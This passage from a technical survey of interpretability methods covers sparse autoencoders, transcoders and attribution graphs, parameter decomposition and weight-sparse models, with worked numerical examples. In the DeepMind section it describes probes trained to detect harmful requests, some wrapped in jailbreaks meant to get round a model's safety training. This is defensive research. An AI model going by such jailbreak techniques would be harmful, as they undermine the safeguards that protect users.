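"It does nothing" is a reasonable explanation of a neuron if it states which inputs it covers. For a ReLU neuron that never fired on 20 million tokens, it is exactly true of those tokens, because the neuron's output was already zero and setting it to zero changes nothing. It could still be false for a rare input outside the test. Sometimes the weights can prove that a neuron never fires. Normalization limits the length of the vector x that a layer reads to some maximum R, so w_in · x can never exceed R times the length of w_in. If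 the bias is negative and larger in size than that, no input can make the neuron fire. A neuron that fails this check might still be dead, but then the claim depends on the test data.

Dead neurons can also inflate the share of neurons counted as explained, so a report on a layer with many dead neurons should count them separately from the neurons whose activity it has explained.

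## From a one-layer model to Claude: learned features in place of neurons

GPT-4 described most neurons in GPT-2 XL badly, but it described some combinations of neurons well. This suggests that researchers could keep the same network and describe it in units other than single neurons. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic tried this in *Towards Monosemanticity*, using a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons, trained to predict text.

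One neuron in this model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team learned 4,096 new directions, or features, from the same layer's activations. A team member then scored neurons and features out of 14 for how clear, specific and consistent their behaviour was, without knowing which were which. The samples covered the whole range of activation, not only the top. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant the scorer couldn't form a hypothesis about the neuron.

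The team had first tried to train models whose neurons each had one meaning, by letting very few neurons fire at once. This removed superposition, but the neurons still had several meanings. Bricken and colleagues explain why with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only in the first context, the model gets that word right but has to guess among three words in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires in two contexts, the model always has to guess between two words, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

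### How a sparse autoencoder works

The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that the team trained on 8 billion of the layer's activation vectors. For an activation vector x, it computes

f_i = ReLU(e_i · (x − b) + c_i)

x̂ = b + Σ f_i d_i

Here f_i is the strength of feature i, e_i is the list of weights that detects it, and d_i is its direction, with length 1. The constants b and c_i are biases. The reconstruction x̂ is meant to match x, and training minimises the average of

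‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features for every token, and nobody could interpret the result.

Suppose three neurons have activations (3, 4, 0.2). The dictionary includes one feature with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and another with direction (0, 0, 1). Each feature's detecting weights equal its direction, b is zero, both c_i are −0.2 and λ is 0.4. Then

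f₁ = ReLU(0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 − 0.2) = 4.8

f₂ = ReLU(0.2 − 0.2) = 0

The reconstruction is 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.88, 3.84, 0), which leaves an error of (0.12, 0.16, 0.2). The squared error is 0.08 and the penalty is 0.4 × 4.8 = 1.92, so the total is 2.00. A perfect reconstruction, with strengths of 5 and 0.2, has no error but a penalty of 0.4 × 5.2 = 2.08. Training therefore leads to the imperfect version, which makes the strong feature slightly too weak and drops the faint one.

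The training objective therefore causes some error, however long training lasts. *Methodological disaster zone*, a critical essay on these methods, adds that even an autoencoder with no error would not show which features are the true ones, because other dictionaries could fit equally well.

### What the features captured in the small model

One feature responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. When the team artificially increased the feature's activation, the model produced Arabic characters. No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic script. The neuron whose activations best match the feature's responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and at least 27 neurons contribute noticeably to the feature's direction, so a complete list of neuron descriptions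 could easily have omitted Arabic.

Two checks suggest that the features aren't just patterns in the text. A second model, trained from different random weights, had a very similar Arabic feature (correlation 0.91). When the team shuffled the first model's weights and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations, most of the features either tracked a single token or made little sense.

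The features found depend on the size of the dictionary, however. With a dictionary of 512 features, the team found one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 it found three, including one for strings that encode ordinary text, and larger dictionaries had more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. They think smaller dictionaries may give a useful summary of the finer features, but because features split, nobody can say what share of all features a dictionary contains.

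To measure how much of the layer the 4,096 features captured, the team replaced the neurons' activations with a reconstruction built from the features. This kept 79% of the reduction in loss that the layer provides compared with setting it to zero. With 131,072 features and a weaker penalty, the reconstruction kept 94.5%.

Neither figure measures how accurate the descriptions are, because the features kept their exact strengths on every token, whether or not anyone could say what they meant. A stricter test would replace those strengths with a language model's predictions from the descriptions. Bricken and colleagues estimated that this would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for 100,000 features on a single text of 4,096 tokens. The scores for features also left out 168 features that never fired on 100 million examples and 292 that almost never did, which together made up 11% of the dictionary.

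### Claude 3 Sonnet and concepts too rare for the dictionary

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) next tested whether the method would work on a model in public use. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, they applied it to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features.

Many features were abstract. One fires on functions in code that add numbers, including functions that only call another function that adds. When the team forced this feature to a high value while the model processed code that multiplied 1 by 2, the model output 3 and described the code as returning a sum. For 82% of randomly sampled features, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. Randomly chosen features also scored better than randomly chosen neurons when Claude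 3 Opus, a larger model, described them and predicted their activations.

Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token. They explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations at one point in the model, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the features never fired in a test of 10 million tokens, and about 12 million did.

Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. They then looked for features representing chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how common it was. A dictionary with N live features had about an even chance of containing a feature for a concept that occurs slightly less often than once in N tokens.

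By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with around a billion live features, about 80 times as many as the team had. If every feature has to appear a fixed number of times during training, the training data must grow by the same factor. The computation required is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the amount of data, so it would rise roughly 7,000-fold.

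A concept without its own feature may still be represented in the reconstruction through a combination of features. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which the features "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would identify together. A description of either feature alone would not mention New York City.

### Ninety-eight per cent of the loss, ten per cent of the compute

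Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained the 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4 mentioned earlier (*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). Their autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each token and sets the rest to zero, instead of penalising feature strengths. This avoids making strong features too weak, as the penalty did in the example above. Other changes to training cut the share of dead features to 7%.

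The reconstruction that reduced GPT-4's performance to that of a model trained with 10% as much compute also recovered 98.2% of the loss, relative to a baseline that sets the residual stream to zero.

The percentage is so high because the comparison is so easy. The residual stream carries everything the earlier layers have computed, and zeroing it ruins the model. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, zeroing the stream raises this to 12.0, and every tenfold cut in training compute adds 0.2 (the numbers are invented):

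| Loss with the reconstruction | Share of loss recovered | Compute needed for an equally good model |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2.2 | 98% | 10% |
| 2.4 | 96% | 1% |
| 2.6 | 94% | 0.1% |

Near the top of the scale, each percentage point lost represents a great deal of what the model learned. Most of the fall in loss from 12.0 comes from learning simple things, such as which words are common, that even a very weak model picks up. Later training reduces the loss much less, and an incomplete dictionary can erase those smaller gains.

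Figures from different studies are also hard to compare because their baselines differ. The 79% for the one-layer model was measured against removing an MLP layer, which does far less damage than zeroing the stream, so GPT-4's 98.2% does not indicate a better reconstruction. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) uses a third formula, 2 minus the ratio of the new loss to the old, which would give 90% for the second row of the table. The paper warns against comparing its values with those in other papers.

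Gao and colleagues also replaced the features' strengths in GPT-2 Small with values predicted from simple explanations. Each explanation was a set of word patterns that an algorithm extracted from examples. In the best case, the model did better than one that predicts each token from the previous token alone. But it lost most of what the autoencoder had captured, which shows that a good reconstruction can remain largely unexplained. Richer explanations might do better, since the ones tested could express only very simple patterns.

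*Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) proposes adjusting a model's weights to suit its autoencoder. This can reduce the damage, but the autoencoder then describes an altered model, much as the readable ConvNeXt was not the original InceptionV1.

### Whether a larger dictionary would remove the error

Gao and colleagues found that the error falls predictably as they spend more on the autoencoder. For GPT-4, their fitted curve is

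unexplained share of variance = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

where C is the autoencoder's training compute as a fraction of what GPT-4's own training used. At C = 1, which is thousands of times more than they spent, about 15% would be unexplained. On this curve no amount of compute brings the figure below 9%. The extrapolation is very long, but adding the constant 0.09 clearly improved the fit. They suggest that activations may contain something other than sparse features, possibly unstructured noise.

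In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined how much of the error a fixed linear formula could predict from the original activations in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. A feature missing from the dictionary should produce this kind of predictable error. In the three-neuron example, the dropped feature leaves an error on the third neuron equal to that neuron's activation.

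About half of the error was predictable in this way, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% between autoencoders. The error's direction was harder to predict than its size, for which 70 to 95% of the variance was explained. Larger dictionaries gave better reconstructions but did poorly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

The unpredictable part is the greater obstacle to full coverage. In the middle layers, when the number of active features per token was held fixed, larger dictionaries reduced only the predictable part, while the unpredictable part stayed at about the same share of the total variance. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on each part, the one for the unpredictable part had a higher error and its features were harder to interpret. The unpredictable part also worsened the model's predictions in proportion to its own size.

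Choosing feature strengths more carefully for each input hardly reduced the unpredictable error. Using the outputs of autoencoders from earlier in the network reduced it more, so some of the error probably comes from the method. The researchers did not show that any particular amount of error must always remain.

### Replacing the neurons and tracing a prediction

A sparse autoencoder describes what is present at one point in a network. To explain a prediction, researchers also need to know how some features cause others. A transcoder is a similar network that takes the same input as an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output, so its features can stand in for the layer's neurons.

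Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to the outputs of all later MLP layers as well as their own. The predicted output of layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = W_(1→ℓ) a_1 + W_(2→ℓ) a_2 + … + W_(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ

where a_1 is the list of feature strengths in layer 1, and W_(1→ℓ) contains the directions along which those features write to layer ℓ.

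When 10 million features replaced every neuron in an 18-layer model, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. The team had excluded prompts the original got wrong and easy ones, on which it was more than 80% confident, so the figure for ordinary text could be higher. The reconstruction error was 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, even though the team used up to 30 million features for Haiku. Errors can also build up, because those in early layers change what later layers receive.

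To study a particular prompt, the team corrects the replacement model by measuring its error at every layer and token and adding that error back as a constant. The team also fixes the attention patterns and normalization divisors at their original values. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but only because of these corrections.

The team can then draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. For example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote that word's first letter, and from there to the answer. "National" has almost no effect in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues think it mainly influences where the model attends, which the graph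 cannot show because the attention patterns are held fixed.

The added corrections appear as error nodes. These can contribute to a feature or to the answer, but nothing leads into them, so an explanation that reaches an error node has to stop there. The team uses two scores to measure how much of a graph is free of them:

| Replacement for the neurons | Inputs from known sources (completeness) | Influence traced back to the prompt (replacement score) | Average path length |
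|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 steps |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 steps |

The first score counts each step separately, while the second counts only paths that are free of errors from start to finish. If 80% of the influence at each step comes from known sources, then about 0.80^2.3, or 60%, remains over a path of average length. For the separate transcoders, the same estimate is 0.78^3.7, or 40%. Both estimates are close to the real scores. Small gaps at each step therefore compound into a large gap in the explanation, and the cross-layer version's advantage comes mostly from its shorter paths.

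But the model may not have taken the shorter path. With separate transcoders, a graph about capital cities contained features for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforced one another over several layers. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features in the first layer. If the model uses the longer process, the simpler graph misrepresents it.

The researchers tested this by changing features and comparing the effects in the corrected replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Graphs are also slow to read. A full graph can have millions of connections, so the team removes the least influential parts. Cutting one graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

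In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the same team reported that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The researchers knew the method well, and they were judging complete explanations of single predictions, which are much harder to produce than descriptions of individual features.

Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons whose small activations had been removed, though later work on Llama 3.1 8B found that neurons can be as sparse as learned features. Anthropic released tools for drawing the graphs on open models in May 2025. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

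### Google DeepMind's negative results

An incomplete dictionary could still be useful if it contained the concepts people care about. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by trying to detect harmful requests to a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters.

Their baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's activations. They trained it on labelled requests. Some included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get round a model's safety training, and others contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. The final test used different datasets and jailbreaks. The team expected a classifier based on a few meaningful features to ignore accidental patterns and so do better on the new data.

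The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new test. No single feature could separate the training examples well. Classifiers with about 20 features could, and they also did well on similar examples, but they did distinctly worse on the new test. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's whole reconstruction, with no limit on the number of features. This probe also did worse on the new test than a probe on the original activations. This result matters most for the question of coverage because it suggests that the reconstruction had lost information about harmful intent that was in the model.

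The features did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether a request ended in a bracket. The team corrected this before running the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simpler methods could detect such problems about as well. They also found that features sometimes did better on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of other classifiers brought no consistent improvement. In a later post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they warn that a lower reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness.

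Smith and colleagues concluded that autoencoders were unlikely to transform interpretability and made further work on them a lower priority. They still expected autoencoders to help explore unexplained behaviour.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, replied that the experiment did not test whether a dictionary was complete. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not help, because a classifier that uses only a few concepts need not generalise better than one that uses everything. Another commenter pointed out that the model's concept of harmful intent might differ slightly from that of the people who labelled the data. A feature could then represent the model's concept correctly and still do badly on the test.

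These are good objections to the results with one feature or 20, but they don't explain why the unrestricted probe did worse on the reconstruction. The DeepMind researchers also replied that no single experiment had changed their minds. They were influenced by several failures on practical tasks and by known faults such as missing features, and they thought a major advance should have produced convincing uses more easily.

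Marks agreed that the results were a serious setback for "enumerative safety", the hope of making a model safe by listing everything it represents and checking the list. But he had never relied on that hope, and wanted to use features to correct a model when nobody has data that isolates the fault. In earlier work, he and his colleagues had taken a classifier that predicted people's professions and stopped it from relying on gender by finding and removing the gender features. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, and he accepted that this made the demonstration less impressive.

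### The gap in 2026

When Templeton and colleagues reposted the Claude 3 Sonnet paper in May 2026, they wrote in the abstract that their set of features was incomplete. They also said they lacked rigorous methods for checking whether features faithfully capture the model's computations. Even if a much larger dictionary completed the set, those methods would still be missing.

Standard tests can also miss part of the gap. Goodfire describes a way to train autoencoders that saves computing resources by storing numbers less precisely. These autoencoders seemed to perform almost as well on a benchmark of 113 classification tasks, but the benchmark did not detect that their reconstructions were worse on rare tokens with unusually large activations.

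## Small language models taken apart by their weights or trained to be sparse

Replacing a model's activations with learned features always left some reconstruction error, which two groups have tried to avoid. Researchers at Goodfire split a model's weights into parts that add up exactly to the original weights. A team at OpenAI trained new models in which nearly all weights are zero, which leaves far fewer connections to explain.

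### Writing a weight matrix as a sum

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe Goodfire's method, which they call adversarial parameter decomposition. It writes each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each part has a reading direction v and a writing direction u. Given an input x, it outputs (v · x) u, so its output always lies along the same line, as a neuron's does. Δ is the remainder of W after subtracting the parts, so the parts and Δ always sum to W.

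Take a matrix W with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). It is the sum of a part A, with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), and a part B, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1):

| Input | Output of A | Output of B | Output of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (4, 4) | (0, 0) | (4, 4) |
| (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (2, −2) | (2, −2) |
| (1, 0) | (2, 2) | (1, −1) | (3, 1) |

If the network mostly receives inputs like the first two, one part is usually enough. We could also split W by columns, into a part with rows (3, 0) and (1, 0) and another with rows (0, 1) and (0, 3). These add up to W as well, but all of the network's usual inputs would need both. An exact sum guarantees that no weight is missing, but not that the split is a good one. Even random parts would give an exact sum, since Δ would make up the difference.

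The method therefore looks for parts such that each input needs only a few of them. A second network takes in the model's activations and gives every part a "causal importance" between 0 and 1 at each token. A part with importance 1 has to stay at full strength, while one with importance 0 should be removable, wholly or partly, without changing the prediction. The method always treats Δ as unimportant. Training adjusts the parts and the second network together, penalising changes in the model's predictions, high total importance, parts that are important too often, and a large Δ.

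The unimportant parts have to be removable in any combination, because two parts can cancel each other's effects. Suppose we added two parts to A and B, C with rows (5, 0) and (0, 0), and −C. The sum would still be W, and removing both new parts would change nothing. But removing only C would change the output for (1, 1) from (4, 4) to (−1, 4). During training, the method weakens the supposedly unimportant parts by random amounts, and also by amounts that a search picks to disrupt the output as much as possible.

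That search is the main difference from the 2025 versions. The first, attribution-based parameter decomposition, stored every part as a full set of weights, so each part took as much memory as the model. The second, stochastic parameter decomposition, introduced the more compact u and v form but tested only random combinations. Researchers used both mainly on toy models, although one group applied the second to a single layer of GPT-2 Small.

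### A language model in 10,000 parts

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on general text. They left out the table that converts tokens to vectors and back, so the exact sum covers about 28 million of those parameters, in 24 matrices.

The decomposition allowed for 38,912 parts, of which 9,972 were ever noticeably important. The model needs an average of 205 parts per token. The list of important parts is shorter than a list of the model's 12,288 MLP neurons would be, even though it also covers the attention layers.

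How much performance the parts keep depends on which of them run. The last column gives the share of its training after which the original model had reached the same loss:

| What runs | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant parts at random strengths, without Δ | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
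| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The full sum is complete, but the short description of each token, which makes the method useful, omits a good deal. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the dictionary for GPT-4 kept 10% on a similar measure after replacing activations at a single layer, while this decomposition covers every layer. The comparison is only rough because the two models are so different.

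The parts marked unimportant are also not fully removable. A 20-step search for the most damaging combination shifted the model's predictions by a KL divergence (a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions) of 0.83, and a 320-step search shifted them by 40.2. Setting all the weight matrices to zero shifts them by 67.2. Some vulnerability may be unavoidable, since a long enough search can line up tiny effects that would never otherwise coincide, but the researchers think a better decomposition could be much more robust.

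To test whether the parts are interpretable, the researchers showed a language model several texts on which a part was important and one on which it was not, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The model did about as well with the parts as with the features of ordinary transcoders, once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. This test measures whether a part's examples have something in common, but not the share of parts with a correct description. Some of the automatic labels were wrong. For example, those for two parts in the second layer left out that these parts respond mainly near the start of a text.

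One result suggests that the parts reflect the model and not just the method's settings. The team repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many parts available, and each time about 6,500 to 7,000 were in use (on a slightly different definition). In transcoders, by contrast, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size, because of feature splitting.

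Based on the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues list, the second network has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

### Six parts or 150

Given "The princess lost", the model assigns "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of parts that could produce this word and found six. Four carry the information that "princess" is female to the next token. The other two respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely.

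This is a neat explanation, but it leaves out most of the computation. The team ran a second search that also required the prediction to survive damaging combinations of the other parts, and this kept 150 parts. The table shows the probability of "her" under each description:

| Parts kept | All others removed | Others at random strengths | Others at the worst strengths found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
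| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six parts are enough to produce "her", but they do not suppress the parts of the model that favour other words. Both sets also make the model far more confident than the full model is, a sign that something is still missing. The researchers did not try to understand all 150 parts. They also explained how the model correctly predicts ">" after the prompt "<u,v". That explanation needed 158 parts, and they could not work out what one of them does.

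Another part is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". To test their understanding of it, the team replaced the direction it writes with the one that promotes the letter "o", and the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. The team had picked an easy case, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects, but the edit still confirms that they had identified what the part does.

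Even a correct description of every part would not explain the MLP layers, because each neuron combines the contributions of several parts. Suppose one part adds 3 to a neuron's input, another adds −2, and the neuron has a ReLU. Together they produce an activation of 1, but the first alone would produce 3 and the second alone 0, so the effect of each part depends on the other. Bushnaq and colleagues draw attribution graphs of the parts, but these graphs are not enough to compute the model's answer. They also saw signs that some parts do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input points along the part's reading direction or against it. The two poles of a neuron raise the same difficulty.

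### Training most weights to be zero

The OpenAI team changed the model instead. In an ordinary transformer, every neuron has a connection to every entry of the residual stream, so each one has thousands of weights to explain. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers whose neurons have only a few. (Leo Gao also led the work on the GPT-4 dictionary.)

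After every training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all weights in use and gradually reduced the number. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily spread a concept over many entries of the residual stream, so training discourages superposition. The models also keep only a quarter of their activations at each point.

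The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model has to choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected units, that could do it with every other unit fixed at its average activation. A unit is a neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one entry of the residual stream. For the same accuracy, the circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with the same overall loss.

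### The circuit that closes a quotation mark

In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one, and the same goes for single marks. One sparse model does this with 12 units and nine connections. Take the line print("hello, where the tokenizer treats the bracket and the quotation mark as one token:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on an opening bracket with either kind of quotation mark. It detects that a string has begun.
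2. A second neuron in that layer is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single.
3. Much later, in the layer numbered 10, an attention head reads the first neuron's signal as its key, which determines where the head attends. It reads the second neuron's signal as its value, which is what the head copies.
4. At the last token, the head's query is a positive constant. The head therefore attends to whichever earlier token has a large key, and this is the opening mark.
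5. The head copies the value from there. A positive value makes the closing double mark more likely, and a negative value the single one.

With invented numbers, suppose the query is 1, the key is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other tokens, and the value is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single mark. The opening mark then gets e⁶ / (e⁶ + 9), or about 98%, of the attention, so the head outputs about 0.98 for a double mark and −0.98 for a single mark.

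Unlike most circuits in language models, this one is small enough to check completely, but it explains these units only on this task. It uses nine of the 41 connections that the two neurons and two attention channels have to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues found that only some of the circuit's units have the same meaning throughout the training text.

Larger circuits were harder to explain. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, a model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and checks whether the average is high enough for two. The researchers correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is good evidence for the explanation, since nothing else about the task suggests that long lists would cause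 errors. However, the units in this circuit have 283 other connections, and the researchers left out further units with another 1,217. They worked through three of the 20 tasks by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day.

In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) reproduced the main results but also reported evidence that the circuits do not reflect what the models compute. As the princess example shows, a search for the smallest set of parts that gives the right answer can find a shortcut within the model. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that this problem is likely wherever researchers search this way without testing damaging combinations. Gao and colleagues checked that removing a circuit ruins the model's performance on its task, but they acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test, in which the units outside a circuit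 take values from unrelated text instead of staying at their averages.

### How many of the remaining weights have an explanation

Understanding a few circuits in a sparse model reveals little about the rest of it. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) sampled weights from the MLP layers and tried to explain them one at a time, without choosing a task first.

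The researchers set a weight to zero and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short programs, each meant to pick out the tokens where the weight matters. One program, for example, returns "true" on the words "import" and "from". To score each program, the researchers restored the weight only on the tokens it picked out and measured how much of the lost performance came back. They then restored the weight only on the other tokens. A good program recovers at least 75% of the lost performance in the first test and at most 25% in the second, and picks out no more than half of all tokens.

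Many programs passed by luck, so the researchers tested each again on ten new samples of text:

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable explanation |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a higher range for sparse models, 12 to 31%. The choice of language model changed the results of a looser test by up to 30 percentage points, but the sparse models scored higher on every version of the test. Weights with a large effect on the loss were also more likely to have an explanation, and in the sparse models about a quarter of these weights passed.

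Zero weights can inflate coverage in the same way as dead neurons. If 99% of a model's weights are zero and 15% of the others have an explanation, then counting the zeros as explained brings coverage to 99.15%. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim include the zeros when they conclude that the "great majority" of parameters have explanations. This is correct, but 85% of the nonzero weights are still unexplained.

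The 15% may be too low, because the programs could look only at nearby tokens and could not express "inside an open string" or "refers to a person". It may also be too high, because a program describes when a weight matters but not what it contributes. Describing individual weights does add detail. For example, one neuron would normally be described only as firing on numbers, but the programs for several of its nine nonzero input weights pick out numbers with one, two or three digits. "Detects numbers" is therefore a summary of several narrower detectors.

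### Neurons without an activation function

Models with sparse weights use graphics processors inefficiently. These processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On an H100, a common chip for AI, the units that multiply solid blocks are about 16 times as fast as the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability.

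Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, proposes a kind of sparsity that hardware handles better. The new layer, called sgatlin, replaces a transformer's MLP layer. It holds a very large pool of neurons and uses only a few for each token:

output = Σ g_i (w_in,i · z) w_out,i

Here z is the layer's input vector, and g_i is the gate of neuron i. A small gating network sets the gates, leaving all but eight at zero. The full layer runs several such groups in parallel. The neurons have no activation function, so once the gates are fixed, the layer only multiplies and adds, and the contributions of the selected neurons add up. Each neuron has one reading direction and one writing direction, like the parts in Goodfire's decomposition, but here training builds them into the model.

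The gating network chooses among a million neurons by computing two lists of 1,000 scores. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of scores, one from each list, so a larger pool adds little computation. In the biggest models, each token uses less than 0.1% of the layer's parameters.

Schug trained models of up to 4 billion parameters and compared sgatlin at equal compute with two ordinary dense layers and two mixtures of experts, which, like sgatlin, use only some of their parameters for each token. The models were compared on perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. Schug reports that sgatlin improved perplexity across the four compute budgets, but describes it only as "competitive" in the detailed comparison. Adding an activation function to sgatlin made perplexity worse, raising it from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1 at 1.2 billion parameters.

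The evidence that the layer is interpretable comes from a much smaller, four-layer model trained on children's stories. For each token, Schug recorded which neurons the gates selected and how strongly, then looked for other tokens with a similar selection. The nearest matches for "dog" included "cat", "bunny" and "kitten", and those for the name "Max" were mostly other names. For "wore", even the nearest matches were distant and had no obvious connection. This shows that the model reuses groups of neurons for similar words, but a full explanation would also have to describe the individual neurons and account for why the gating network selects them.

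### Explaining a model or replacing it

Parameter decomposition is the only one of these methods that starts from an existing model and leaves its weights unchanged. The other two produce new models, so, as with Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1, the findings may not hold for the models people use.

Gao and colleagues tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's before every layer. Training favored accurate predictions even when the computation switched from one model to the other partway through. If the bridges are accurate, changing one readable unit in the sparse model should translate into a meaningful change in the dense one.

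In one test, both models read code with a double quotation mark. The researchers changed the sparse model's unit for the type of mark to "single" and translated this change through the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, where they changed a unit that tracks whether a line should end in a colon. Both models had only four layers, and the team calls the results preliminary. The results show that the dense model has a direction for the type of quotation mark, but not that it uses the same circuit as the sparse model.

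None of these models is close to frontier size. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 2,600 times as many as the model Goodfire decomposed. The mathematics of the decomposition doesn't limit it to small models, but Bushnaq and colleagues say they need a more efficient method and better searches for damaging combinations.

Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale weight-sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They hope to reach the ability of GPT-3, which at their estimated ratio would take 100 to 1,000 times the computation used to train GPT-3 itself. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones. In a post on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao says that having to train a new model is a downside, but that the team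 accepts it because doing so makes the circuits so clean.

Sgatlin has no such disadvantage at the sizes Schug tested, but the largest training budget was 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, about one 50,000th of GPT-3's. An advantage at that scale may not hold at larger ones, and nobody has yet tried to interpret even the 4-billion-parameter version.

The Goodfire and OpenAI teams both suggest explaining only what a large model does on a narrow set of inputs, which would take less work. Gao and colleagues mention deception and refusal as possible targets. A sparse model bridged to a large one could then be much smaller, but it would leave most of the large model's neurons unexplained.

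## Llama 3.1 8B: reading neurons by what they add to the output

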